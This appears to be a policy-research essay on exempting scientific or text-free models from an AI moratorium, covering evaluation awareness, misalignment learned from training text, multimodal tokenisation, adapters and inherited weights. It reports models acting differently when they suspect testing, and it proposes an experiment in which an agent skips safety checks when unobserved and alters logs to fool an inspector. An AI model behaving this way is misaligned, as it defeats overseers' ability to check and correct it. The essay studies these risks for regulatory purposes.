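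Language models show how much difference text makes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people supervise these systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

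A model may consider that it is being tested without acting any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used for this reason. An investigator with access to the model's internal signals looked for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Such cases appeared in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Because the measure depends on internal signals rather than written reasoning, researchers could try something similar on a text-free agent.

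### Whether models learn misbehaviour by reading about it

Human writing contains many stories about AI that lies and rebels, and training on them may teach a language model to behave the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models misbehave notably more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

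This finding counts in favour of the data-domain criterion. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that filtering could change a model's general tendencies, but here the training data clearly changed one. A model trained without text can't pick up the idea that AIs are supposed to rebel.

Removing text takes away one source of bad tendencies, but it also takes away a promising way to correct them. A model without language can't pick up the idea that AIs are supposed to behave well, and the big improvement in the experiment came from adding examples of good behaviour. Models trained on those examples still misbehaved in 9% of cases. The experiment is also weak evidence about misbehaviour that comes from rewards. The agent that ran past the coin wasn't trained on stories, and adding stories about obedient agents wouldn't have helped it.

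### Thought without words

Evidence from people suggests that thinking doesn't require language, so we can't assume a model is incapable of much scheming just because it has no text. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that modern humans use language mainly to communicate. Their evidence is a double dissociation: some people lose most of their language and can still reason, while others have fluent language but impaired reasoning. MIT News reports Fedorenko's conclusion that the brain's language mechanisms aren't really engaged when people think.

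Jeffrey Watumull disagrees, arguing in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. The argument draws on the philosophy of art and a theory of grammar, so it doesn't directly answer the evidence from brain damage. A better objection to that evidence is that adults who lose their language have already used it for decades to learn what they know. Their reasoning shows that thought can continue without language, but not that they could have developed the same thoughts without it. This matters for an exemption because a text-free model has never had language.

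This objection doesn't apply to animals. Some plovers drag a wing as if it were broken and lead a predator away from the nest. This may be an inherited routine that requires no more understanding than the organisms that played dead had. The behavior of scrub jays is harder to explain this way. If another bird watches a jay hide food, the jay may come back later and move it, and jays that have stolen food themselves are much more likely to do so. They seem to use their own experience to anticipate what a rival will do. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition of deception on the study of animal signals, so the definition doesn't require words. But unlike a jay, which has lived among other jays, a protein model has never encountered anyone to deceive.

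Some philosophers would say that even a jay believes nothing. Donald Davidson argued that to have a belief, a creature must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and that it can learn this only by interpreting what others say. When a dog barks up an oak after the cat has slipped into a maple, people naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog believes the cat is in the oak, in the tallest tree, or in the tree the cat climbed yesterday. Without language, nothing seems to settle which of these it believes.

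The usual reply is that a belief can be vague and still be a belief, and that the dog's belief explains why it stays at the oak. This reply rests on functionalism, which Park and colleagues describe as the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. They also describe a stricter view from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which requires internal states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that do so in ways that mostly fit everyday explanations of what people do. The Sokoban network plausibly meets the first two requirements, since its internal routes can be wrong and editing them changes its moves. It is doubtful that it meets the third, because people can use one belief for many purposes and the network uses its routes only to push boxes.

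An official doesn't have to settle whether Davidson is right. Even if a text-free agent can't have beliefs, it can still pass an inspection by behaving differently during the test. The argument matters more for predicting how far that behaviour would carry over to new situations. A system that represents what its overseer knows could deceive a new overseer in a new way, while one that has learned a routine would probably fail once the inspection changed.

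### A test that would change the verdict

The evidence supports fairly confident conclusions that today's protein, weather and medical imaging models are unlikely to pursue goals of their own or to deceive anyone strategically. Nothing in their training rewards them for influencing the world, and their data contain almost nothing about the people who supervise them. Occasional checks of very large versions are still worthwhile, because the direct experiments used much smaller systems.

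The verdict doesn't extend to text-free agents that learn from rewards. They can plan and pursue the wrong goal, and selection can teach them to fool an inspection. What they appear to lack is an understanding of the inspector. Researchers could look for it in a simulated warehouse where an agent earns rewards for sorting parcels and can earn more by skipping a safety check:

1. During training, a patrolling robot ends the run if it sees the agent skip the check. The agent should learn to skip it only when the robot is out of sight.
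2. The researchers then replace the robot with an inspector that never watches but reads a logbook at the end of the day. Practice in another task has already taught the agent how to alter logbooks, but hiding a skipped check has never been a reason to do so.
3. They find the internal signal that tracks whether the inspector knows about a skipped check, and edit it in the way that Bush and colleagues edited routes.

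An agent that had only learned to avoid the robot's line of sight would skip the check and leave the logbook alone. If it altered the logbook at the first opportunity, and editing the signal reliably made it stop doing so, it would be acting on what the inspector knows, which would be strategic deception without language. Legislators would then have to treat large text-free agents much like chatbots, even if their training data were clean.

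## Whether output type still separates models once everything is tokens

An inspector can see what ESM2 produces by reading its list of output tokens, which contains little besides amino acids. Many newer general models have a single list for words, pieces of pictures and slices of sound, and one network chooses from the whole list. For these models, it isn't obvious what "cannot produce natural language" means.

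### How a picture becomes a row of numbers

Text is the easy case, because a program can simply number the words and word fragments. For pictures, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

1. A program cuts the picture into patches, and a network summarises each patch as a list of numbers.
2. The program compares each summary with a codebook, a numbered set of typical summaries learned from many pictures, and finds the nearest entry.
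3. The number of that entry becomes the token for the patch.
4. To get a picture back, another network looks up the entries and redraws the patches.

A toy version skips the summaries and compares brightness directly. The picture is four pixels by four, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 9 (white). The codebook has four entries, with the pixels listed row by row: entry 0 is all black (0, 0, 0, 0), entry 1 is all white (9, 9, 9, 9), entry 2 is white on the left (9, 0, 9, 0), and entry 3 is white on top (9, 9, 0, 0).

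| Patch | Brightness of its pixels | Nearest entry | Squared difference | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8, 1, 9, 0 | 2 | 2 | 10002 |
| Top right | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 1 | 1 | 10001 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 10000 |
| Bottom right | 9, 8, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 10003 |

The top left patch differs from entry 2 by (8−9)² + (1−0)² + (9−9)² + (0−0)² = 2, and from each of the other entries by 146. The tokens start at 10,000 because this imaginary vocabulary uses the lower numbers for text. The picture becomes the sequence 10002, 10001, 10000, 10003, which a network can process exactly as it would a four-word sentence. A program can cut sound into short slices and match them to a codebook in the same way.

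Real vocabularies are much larger. *MoMa* (2024) describes a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, of which 8,192 stand for pieces of pictures. The model's design is based on that of Chameleon, a Meta model that uses 1,024 tokens for each picture it generates, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024).

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, whatever the token stands for. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Developers train the network with the same loss function they use for proteins and ordinary text.

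### From Gato to any-to-any models

In an early example, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights trained to chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached over half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

Gato's text tokens are numbered 0 to 31,999. Continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, fall into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000. Button presses are numbered 0 to 1,023, overlapping with text. Token 500 can therefore be a fragment of a word or a button press, depending on what came before it, and an inspector who read only Gato's list of tokens couldn't tell which. Reed and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to turn data into tokens.

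Gato took images as input but did not learn to predict them. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor that turns each camera image into a grid of 64 tokens, and reports that the robot performed better when the network also learned to predict future images. Meta then trained Chameleon from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and code. The title of *Emu3* (2024) sums up its approach as "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need". According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), Emu3 interprets and generates both images and video, and a later model, NExT-OMNI, handles text, images, video and audio.

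Researchers call a model any-to-any if it can take in and produce any combination of its modalities. *MODUS* (2026) presents one that has no separate output component for each modality, and predicts that adding audio or three-dimensional structure would depend mainly on data, tokenisation and demand. By contrast, the model in *Modaliff* (Kieu, Do and colleagues, 2026) translates among text, images and audio but keeps each in its own kind of internal sequence, which would probably make its output types easier for an inspector to identify.

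### Output type as a setting

In a model with a shared vocabulary, the developer can choose the output type after training. Suppose the network gives the next token a 50% chance of being the word "small", 30% the word "grey", 15% image token 10002 and 5% image token 10001. If the program blocks all words, the image tokens' probabilities rise to 75% and 25%, and the model produces an image. The weights haven't changed and the network still calculates probabilities for the words, so deleting the one line of code that blocks them would let the model write again.

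Chameleon is a real example, though with images and text reversed. Meta trained it to produce both but released a version that produced only text. Chern and colleagues restored image output by freezing nearly all of the weights and retraining only the part of the last layer that scores image tokens, which has fewer than 40 million weights. Training the resulting model, Anole, took 5,859 images and about half an hour on eight A100 chips. At the chips' top speed, that is about 4.5×10^18 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain a Chameleon model with 7 billion weights. A run that small would go undetected under any proposed moratorium.

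Chern and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and published no scores, so it is unclear how much quality the model lost. They expected the method to work because Chameleon had already learned from pictures. A developer who had trained a model on text and then withheld its text output could presumably restore that output just as easily.

### Paragraphs drawn as pictures

An image generator can also produce language without any text tokens, by drawing the letters. Legible text was for years one of the most persistent problems in image generation, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 0.788 on LongText-Bench and its successor, GPT-Image-2, scored 0.961. Almost all of the gain was in Chinese, because the older model already scored 0.956 in English.

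The texts in that test have fewer than 100 characters. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,600 harder tasks, such as posters, slides and travel guides, some needing more than 1,000 characters. In one example with four sections and a detailed layout, models with published weights left out or garbled much more of the text than proprietary ones. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* advertises an image model that can render text from a short tagline to "a long paragraph". People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

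Some of these systems can also show their working. *Thinking with Video* (2025) tested OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 by having it write out solutions on screen and speak the final answer. The spoken answers were about as accurate as those of leading chatbots on school mathematics, but clearly less accurate on harder competition problems and graduate-level science.

OpenAI treats text in generated images as a possible danger. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert examined pictures such as infographics and judged that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough to help a novice cause harm. OpenAI therefore applied the precautions it uses for models with high biological capability. The system card also reports no evidence of a meaningful cybersecurity risk, on the grounds that image models can't create and execute code. That argument is weak, because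 another program can read code from a picture and run it. OpenAI did test the next version's hacking skills.

A moratorium that tested only for text output would exempt models that generate images or video from text. The EU's rule covers these models as well as those that generate text.

### Which part of an image generator knows the answer

A good objection to treating image generators as language models is that the part that draws may understand very little. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) found that image and video systems drew a correct answer only if a text component had produced it first. In many systems, a language model rewrites the user's request before the drawing starts and often adds the answer. In a model that reasons in text before drawing, 99% of the pictures were correct when the reasoning contained the answer, compared with 10% when it didn't.

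Other tests suggest that drawing models reason poorly by themselves. *MathGen* (2026) asked for mathematically correct pictures, and the open model Qwen-Image succeeded 9.4% of the time. On the deliberately difficult prompts of *GenOlympiad* (2026), even Nano Banana Pro scored only 23.9 out of 100 under strict marking.

This helps only if the regulator can separate the parts. Google built Nano Banana Pro on its language model Gemini 3 Pro, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* lists both text and images as outputs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), OpenAI wouldn't disclose the architecture of Images 2.0, calling it only a "generalist model" or "GPT for images". A company could seek an exemption for the drawing component alone and not mention the language model that feeds it. The rule should therefore apply to every network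 in the system, and inspectors should test the whole system as well as its parts.

### Words read from pixels

Blocking text tokens as input doesn't keep language out either, because a model can read text in a picture. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) introduced a model that stores text as images and recovers more than ten text tokens from each image token. A model with only image tokens could therefore hold a conversation, reading the user's questions from pictures and drawing its replies. Storyboard18's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro stuns users by solving maths problems* (2025) describes a user who uploaded a photograph of a handwritten problem and got back the solution in the same handwriting.

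Part of DeepSeek-OCR's success comes from guessing words from its knowledge of language. When Liang, Ying and colleagues (*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, 2026) corrupted the words and sentences so that this knowledge no longer helped, the model's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Traditional text-recognition software handled the corrupted text much better. DeepSeek-OCR also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens.

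An inspector could use this difference. If an image model reads or repairs ordinary sentences much better than scrambled ones, it must have learned a good deal of language, even if it has never taken in or produced a text token. The inspector could also try to hold a short conversation with the model in pictures. OpenAI did something similar for its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. It gave image models questions written for language models, asked for a picture containing both the reasoning and the final answer, and graded the answer. The models stayed below the company's thresholds for high biological and cyber capability.

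### Any sequence can carry a message

Morse code needs only short and long signals, so any output with at least two distinguishable values could in principle encode a sentence. That includes protein sequences, musical notes and temperature maps. A rule that exempted only models whose outputs cannot encode text would therefore exempt no models.

To convey text through a non-text output, a model must have learned a language and a way to encode it, and somebody has to know how to read the result. A model trained only on weather records has no sentences to encode, but one trained on millions of documents does, and an inspector who looked only at its outputs might not recognise them as text. The risk therefore depends much more on what a model has learned than on its output type.

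### Three meanings of "cannot output language"

A developer who says that a model can't produce language might mean any of three things, and each calls for a different inspection.

| Why the model produces no language | Example | How an inspector could check | How reliable the check is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is switched off | A model with a shared vocabulary whose program blocks all words | Read the vocabulary, remove the block and run the model | High, if the inspector has the weights |
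| The output layer is missing | CLIP, or the text component of an image generator | Attach an output layer and look for words | High if words appear, low if they don't |
| The model never learned language | A weather model | Examine the training data and weight provenance | Only as good as the records |

If a model's text output is switched off, the model should still fail the test, because its owner can switch it back on. The inspector needs the weights and the code that runs the model, since blocked words never reach someone using it through a website. Developers might also train a model to avoid words instead of blocking them. Removing the block may then not be enough, and a short round of further training like Anole's would be a better check.

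It is harder to judge what a missing output layer shows about a model. The text component of Qwen-Image-2.1 reads a prompt and passes numerical signals to the component that draws. *Pixel is All You Need* ran those signals through the text component's output layer, which the image system doesn't use for drawing. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the first token of the correct answer was among the ten most probable tokens. The system drew none of the answers, so anyone who looked only at the pictures would have concluded that it didn't know them.

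To get text from a model like CLIP, the inspector would have to train a new output layer. If that layer soon produced sensible sentences, the inspector would have to check that the layer hadn't learned the language during the inspection. The inspector could, for example, train an identical layer on a network with random weights and compare the two. If the layer produced no words, a better method might still get them from the model.

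No test of the finished model can prove that it never learned language. An inspector has to examine the data, the training code and the history of the weights, and the output-modality criterion was supposed to avoid that work. The training code matters because a model may learn from data that it is never trained to produce. Gato learned to interpret pictures but not to draw them, because its training program ignored picture tokens when calculating the penalty for wrong predictions. A medical model trained to produce only molecules could likewise learn a great deal of language from millions of papers without learning to write.

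### Where the category is still clear

Defenders of the output test can fairly reply that these problems come from general media models, which nobody had in mind when proposing an exemption for science. A weather model that forecasts five quantities, such as temperature and wind speed, at each of 10,000 points always returns exactly 50,000 numbers. It has no word tokens to unblock, and if it was trained without text, it has no language ability that a new output layer could expose. A model that predicts protein structures and returns three coordinates for each atom is just as easy to classify. Someone could use temperatures as a code, but the message would have to come from outside the weather model.

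This reply is convincing, but it depends on both conditions. Numerical output alone isn't enough, because a developer could add three-dimensional structures to a general model, as *MODUS* suggests, and then block all its other outputs. The weather model is safe to classify because it wasn't trained on text, so the output test works best on models that would also pass the data-domain test.

That removes much of the output test's appeal for scientists. A model trained on complete medical papers to produce only molecules would still learn language, even though it couldn't write it. An official could still give its developer an individual permit if the developer kept the weights secure and let inspectors approve any further training. An automatic exemption would be much riskier.

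Drafters who want to keep an output test should list the allowed outputs, such as atomic coordinates, amino acids and physical measurements, instead of forbidding language. General image, video and sound generators would then need permits, but this would hinder little scientific work. Medical imaging needs more care, because a program that removes noise from scans also outputs pictures. It could qualify for the exemption if its developers trained it only on scans and cropped out patients' names and other text that scanners often print in the corners.

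## What it costs to give a scientific model a language interface

A laboratory could train a large protein model that passes both exemption tests and then connect it to an existing chatbot. The usual connector is an adapter, a small trained component that turns one model's internal signals into input for another. Three well-documented systems of this kind took between 14 hours and four days to train on eight chips. No compute limit proposed so far would prevent training runs this small, so it matters what the connection adds and which model that comes from.

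### How an adapter works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. An adapter produces lists of the same length from something other than words. The simplest adapter is a linear layer, which only multiplies and adds. Suppose a protein model summarises a protein as (2, 5), and the language model uses three numbers per token. A linear layer might calculate them like this:

- 1×2 + 0×5 = 2
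- 2×2 + 1×5 = 9
- 3×2 − 1×5 = 1

The language model then receives (2, 9, 1) in place of a word, as if someone had asked "What does (2, 9, 1) do in a cell?" Only the layer's six weights need to be trained. In a realistic case, the scientific model might supply 1,024 numbers and the language model use 4,096 per token. The layer would then have about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as a language model with 7 billion.

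Developers usually train the combined system in two stages:

1. They freeze both models and train only the adapter, on pairs such as a picture and its caption, so that the system learns to predict the caption from the picture.
2. They continue with questions and answers about the pictures. The adapter keeps changing, and often the language model does too, while the image or scientific model stays frozen.

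### From pictures to conversation in 14 hours

The method comes from work on images. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) fed pictures into a language model without changing its weights. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) connected an image model to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, using only a single linear layer. The hypothesis was that both models already represent concepts similarly, so a simple conversion would be enough.

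In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA by connecting CLIP to the chatbot Vicuna with a linear layer. They trained the layer on 595,000 captioned pictures, then trained the layer and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and the positions of objects, without seeing the pictures. On eight A100 chips, the first stage took at most 4 hours and the second at most 10.

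Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers. LLaVA scored 85% as high as a version of GPT-4 that received written descriptions of the pictures, but only 22% as high without the second stage of training. The fully trained model scored 67% on a harder set of pictures. It also made some odd mistakes, such as answering that there was strawberry yogurt in a fridge when the photograph showed strawberries and yogurt separately.

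Training the adapter on more data didn't clearly help. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) compares LLaVA with a system whose adapter was trained on 129 million pairs of pictures and text, over 200 times as many as LLaVA's. That system did better on tests with short answers but worse in conversation.

Microsoft then adapted LLaVA to medical images. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes training on 600,000 captioned images, followed by questions and answers about 60,000 images. According to *LLaVA-Med* (2023), the training took less than 15 hours on eight A100s, and the resulting model beat earlier specialised models on some measures.

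CLIP was trained on English captions, so neither system shows how easily a model trained without text can be connected to a language model. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* predicted that CLIP would be easier to connect than an image model trained only on pictures, so DNA and protein models are a better test.

### Asking questions about DNA and proteins

In *ChatNT*, Richard, de Almeida and colleagues (2024) connected the language model Vicuna to the Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model with 500 million weights trained on raw genomes. They froze Vicuna and trained the DNA model along with the adapter, so training on English answers changed the DNA model's weights too. The training data covered 27 tasks, such as recognising splice sites (the points where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message), and contained 605 million DNA tokens and 273 million English ones. Training took four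 days on eight H100s.

ChatNT's adapter takes the user's question into account when it extracts information from the DNA. On an earlier set of 18 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate copies of the DNA model, each fine-tuned for one task, averaged 0.69. ChatNT did worse than a specialised model at predicting how fast human RNA breaks down. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.74 for the specialised model.

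In *BioReason*, Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) connected a small version of Evo 2 to the language model Qwen3. They froze Evo 2 and fine-tuned Qwen3, partly on explanations written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task was to name the disease that a genetic variant causes, given the DNA and a text description of the gene and its pathway. Another was to decide whether a variant was harmful.

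| System | Named the right disease | Recognised harmful and harmless variants |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 alone | 88% | 70% |
| Qwen3 alone | 93% | 49% |
| Both together | 97% | 80% |

BioReason-Pro joins the protein model ESM3 to the language model Qwen3. In *BioReason-Pro*, a March 2026 preprint from Arc Institute, Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues describe training the system on 133,492 proteins, with example explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The preprint reports that 27 of the developers' colleagues preferred the system's descriptions to entries in a curated protein database 79% of the time. The system did worse on very short proteins and on those without familiar parts.

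Developers can also upgrade such systems by changing the scientific model. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* describes a system built on Evo 2, which can take in a million DNA letters at once, compared with about 12,000 for the model inside ChatNT.

### The compute bill

Eight A100s running for a day at 40% of their top speed of 312 trillion operations per second perform about 8.6×10^19 FLOP. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to train a scientific model at the 10^24 FLOP limit. It is also about a hundredth of 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval.

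| System | Hardware and time | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 8 A100s, up to 14 hours | 5.0×10^19 | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-Med, starting from LLaVA | 8 A100s, under 15 hours | 5.4×10^19 | 0.5% |
| ChatNT | 8 H100s, 4 days | 1.1×10^21 | 11% |

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training LLaVA cost about $220 and training ChatNT about $1,500. The estimate for ChatNT is probably too high, because it assumes the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Counting operations per token instead gives roughly 10^20 FLOP. These figures exclude the cost of writing the example questions and answers.

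The scientific models in the table are small, and an exemption matters only for large ones. But even a large frozen model would add little to the compute required. A laboratory could run the largest ESM3, with 98 billion weights, once over all the proteins used for BioReason-Pro, then store the resulting signals and reuse them throughout the adapter's training. That run would take only about 5×10^19 FLOP, even if every protein had the maximum length of 2,000 amino acids.

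Some language interfaces need no training. *Speak to a Protein* describes a system in which a language model operates scientific software, runs code and displays protein structures for the user. A laboratory could let a chatbot run an exempt model in the same way, and a limit on training compute would not apply.

### Which model supplies the answer

InstaDeep's *Talking biology with ChatNT* (2025) presents ChatNT as an advance on genomics models that are "narrow specialists". ChatNT is better described as a general model with a DNA model added than as a scientific model that has become general. The combined system is less narrow than the DNA model, since it can summarise documents, write simple programs and answer questions unrelated to biology. But Vicuna, its language model, could already do all of that, and Richard and colleagues never changed Vicuna's weights. If a user asks ChatNT for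 a computer program and supplies no DNA, the DNA model contributes nothing.

It is harder to divide the credit for biological answers between the DNA model and the language model. But the BioReason results show how much each part matters, because they include a second DNA model and a smaller version of Qwen3.

| Change to the system | Naming the disease | Recognising harmful variants |
|---|---|---|
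| Evo 2 instead of the Nucleotide Transformer | +0.3 points | +19.3 points |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion weights instead of 1.7 billion | +6.8 points | +7.4 points |

A better DNA model barely improved how well the system named the disease, perhaps because the language model could work out most answers from the description of the gene. It greatly improved how well the system recognised harmful variants, a task on which Qwen3 alone did no better than chance. Cai and colleagues conclude that the scientific model adds little when the language model can answer from what it learned from text, but limits performance when it can't.

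In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested whether six systems rely on the biological data they are given. They first shuffled the DNA or protein sequence and left the text unchanged. If a system relies on the sequence, its accuracy should fall sharply. They also paired conflicting inputs from different cases, such as the DNA signals from one and the gene description from another, and checked which input the answer matched.

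| System | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatNT | Accuracy on splice sites fell from 99% to 50% with shuffled DNA |
| BioReason | Disease accuracy stayed at 84.7% with shuffled DNA; answers followed the text in 97.9% of conflicts |
| BioReason-Pro | Accuracy barely changed with shuffled proteins; answers followed function terms supplied as text in 99.7% of conflicts |
| Prot2Text-V2, which describes proteins | Answers followed the sequence over the protein's name in 97.0% of conflicts |
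| CellWhisperer, which answers questions about cells | Answers followed the cell model's signals over a list of genes in 96.1% of conflicts |

The remaining system has no separate scientific model and receives a cell's genes as text. ChatNT's questions didn't describe the DNA sequence, so it had to rely on the DNA itself. BioReason was given a description and made little use of the DNA, although the signals from Evo 2 contained useful information. BioReason's explanations did not show which information it had used. On 145 test questions, one version of it always stated that the DNA letter T had changed to C, whatever the real change was.

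These results don't contradict the gains from Evo 2 in the original BioReason experiments. Fang and colleagues tested only the disease task, and they used versions from a later study because the original developers hadn't released theirs. In BioReason-Pro, the function terms that determined the answers came from a separate program built on the protein model ESM2. Knowledge from a protein model thus reached the answers as words in the prompt, not through the adapter from ESM3.

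Fang and colleagues tested only biological tasks. An inspector could use the same method on programming or planning problems to see whether an exempt model adds anything to general ability. If the combined system does equally well when the exempt model's signals are scrambled, its general ability comes from the chatbot. The inspector would have to choose problems that the chatbot can't solve alone. Otherwise, the chatbot might ignore useful signals, as BioReason did.

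The answer could be quite different for an exempt model that plans. Suppose a company trained a very capable agent on silent video and used an adapter to connect it to a small chatbot. The agent might decide what to do while the chatbot did little more than translate. The agent could then instruct and persuade people, which it couldn't do before. None of the systems above works this way, but the possibility is another reason not to automatically exempt models trained on everyday video or agents that learn from rewards.

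A language interface also matters for misuse, even if it adds nothing to the model's general ability. Richard and colleagues built ChatNT for biologists who can't program, and the Medical University of Vienna's *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data* gives the same reason for CellWhisperer. A similar interface would make a hazardous biological model easier to use, including for people who mean harm.

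### Teaching the scientific model English instead

A developer could also try to add language to the scientific network itself by continuing its training on English text. The scientific model would then become general, and removing a chatbot wouldn't reverse that change.

Nobody appears to have measured how much compute it takes to give a large scientific model a language interface. In the closest experiment, Chiang and Lee took a small network trained on proteins and fine-tuned it to judge English sentences, not to write them. Even with the largest benefit researchers have found from non-language pretraining, matching a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take more than 6,000 times the compute eight A100s provide in a day.

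An adapter takes little compute because it connects the scientific model to a language model that someone else has already trained. An evader who borrows a model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 avoids nearly all of the compute used to train it, but gets only the general ability that Alibaba trained into it. To get more, the evader would have to train a better language model or teach the scientific network general skills, and either would take far more compute than training an adapter.

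A developer could also try something in between, connecting the models and then training both for much longer on English. With enough training, the scientific network might start to do part of the language model's work, but no published experiment shows how much is enough. The more compute the developer uses to find out, the more likely the run is to need the inspectors' approval.

### Borrowing a chatbot during a moratorium

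ChatNT and BioReason depend on language models whose weights anyone can download. A halt on training wouldn't erase the copies people already have, including those of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments could ask websites to remove the files, but this would inconvenience newcomers and not companies that had already saved copies. Developers could also keep using existing chatbots to write training examples, as they did for LLaVA and BioReason, unless the law restricted the use of those chatbots too.

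The owner of an exempt model could therefore easily find a chatbot to connect it to. But anyone could download the same chatbot without a protein model, so the exemption wouldn't make it more available. Richard and colleagues expect ChatNT to improve as better language models appear. An effective moratorium would mostly stop that source of improvement, while exempt scientific models could continue to grow. Combined systems would get better at biology, but their general ability would stay close to that of the last language models released before the halt, apart from what developers could add with small amounts of further training.

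## How language training can enter through inherited weights

C2S-Scale is a model of human and animal cells, but its weights were trained on language before they were trained on any cell data. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) announced the model, a joint project of Google and Yale University with 27 billion weights, built on Google's Gemma family of language models. An inspector who looked only at the cell data would miss the earlier language training.

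A developer can pass what a language model has learned to a scientific model by starting from the language model's weights, training on its outputs, or combining the two models' weights arithmetically. Researchers do all three openly. An adapter keeps the scientific model and the chatbot as separate parts, but these methods put what the language model learned into the scientific model's own weights, so disconnecting the chatbot doesn't remove it.

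### Starting from a language model's weights

Every training run starts from a set of weights, which can be random numbers or a copy of an existing model's weights. Starting from a copy saves a great deal of compute. Meta trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on about 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training the version with 7 billion weights took about 8×10^22 FLOP, and anyone who downloads it gets the result of that training without repeating it.

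Because biologists can write a cell's gene activity as text, they have a good reason to start from language models. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* describes a method called Cell2Sentence, which lists a cell's most active genes from most to least active. If the genes ACTB, CD3D and IL7R have activities of 40, 9 and 3, the "cell sentence" is "ACTB CD3D IL7R".

Several generations of these models were built from language models. The first was a fine-tuned GPT-2, according to *Transformer-based Single-Cell Language Model* (2024). A later one started from Pythia, a family of open language models. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) reports that the model's developers fine-tuned it on over 57 million human and mouse cells, using the top 200 genes of each. The largest started from Gemma 2, according to the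 model page *C2S Scale Gemma 2 27B*, from the van Dijk Lab, Google Research and Google DeepMind.

Cell sentences would pass even a careful test of content. The gene names come from a published scientific list, and the data determine their order, so an inspector would find no English grammar and no facts about people. One pass over 57 million cells covers 11.4 billion gene names. If each name were one token, fine-tuning the Pythia-based model, which has 410 million weights, would take about 3×10^19 FLOP, too little to need an exemption under any proposed limit.

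The problem arises with larger runs. Suppose a company copies an open language model and trains it on protein data with 5×10^24 FLOP. The limit on post-training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid this, but an exemption based only on the content of the new data would permit it.

### How much language survives, and whether it helps

A short period of training on something other than language can leave a model's language ability almost intact. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 sequences of ordinary random numbers. When asked in English for its favourite animal, the model gave a usable answer about 99% of the time, both before and after this training.

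Longer training can do more damage. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that prolonged training on numbers made a small Pythia model worse at predicting text, while their training barely affected a larger model, OLMo-1B. *CellVerse* (2025) reports that the Pythia-based cell model gave made-up answers in every type of cell question it tested. That might mean the model had lost some of its language ability, but a language model with 410 million weights wasn't very reliable to begin with.

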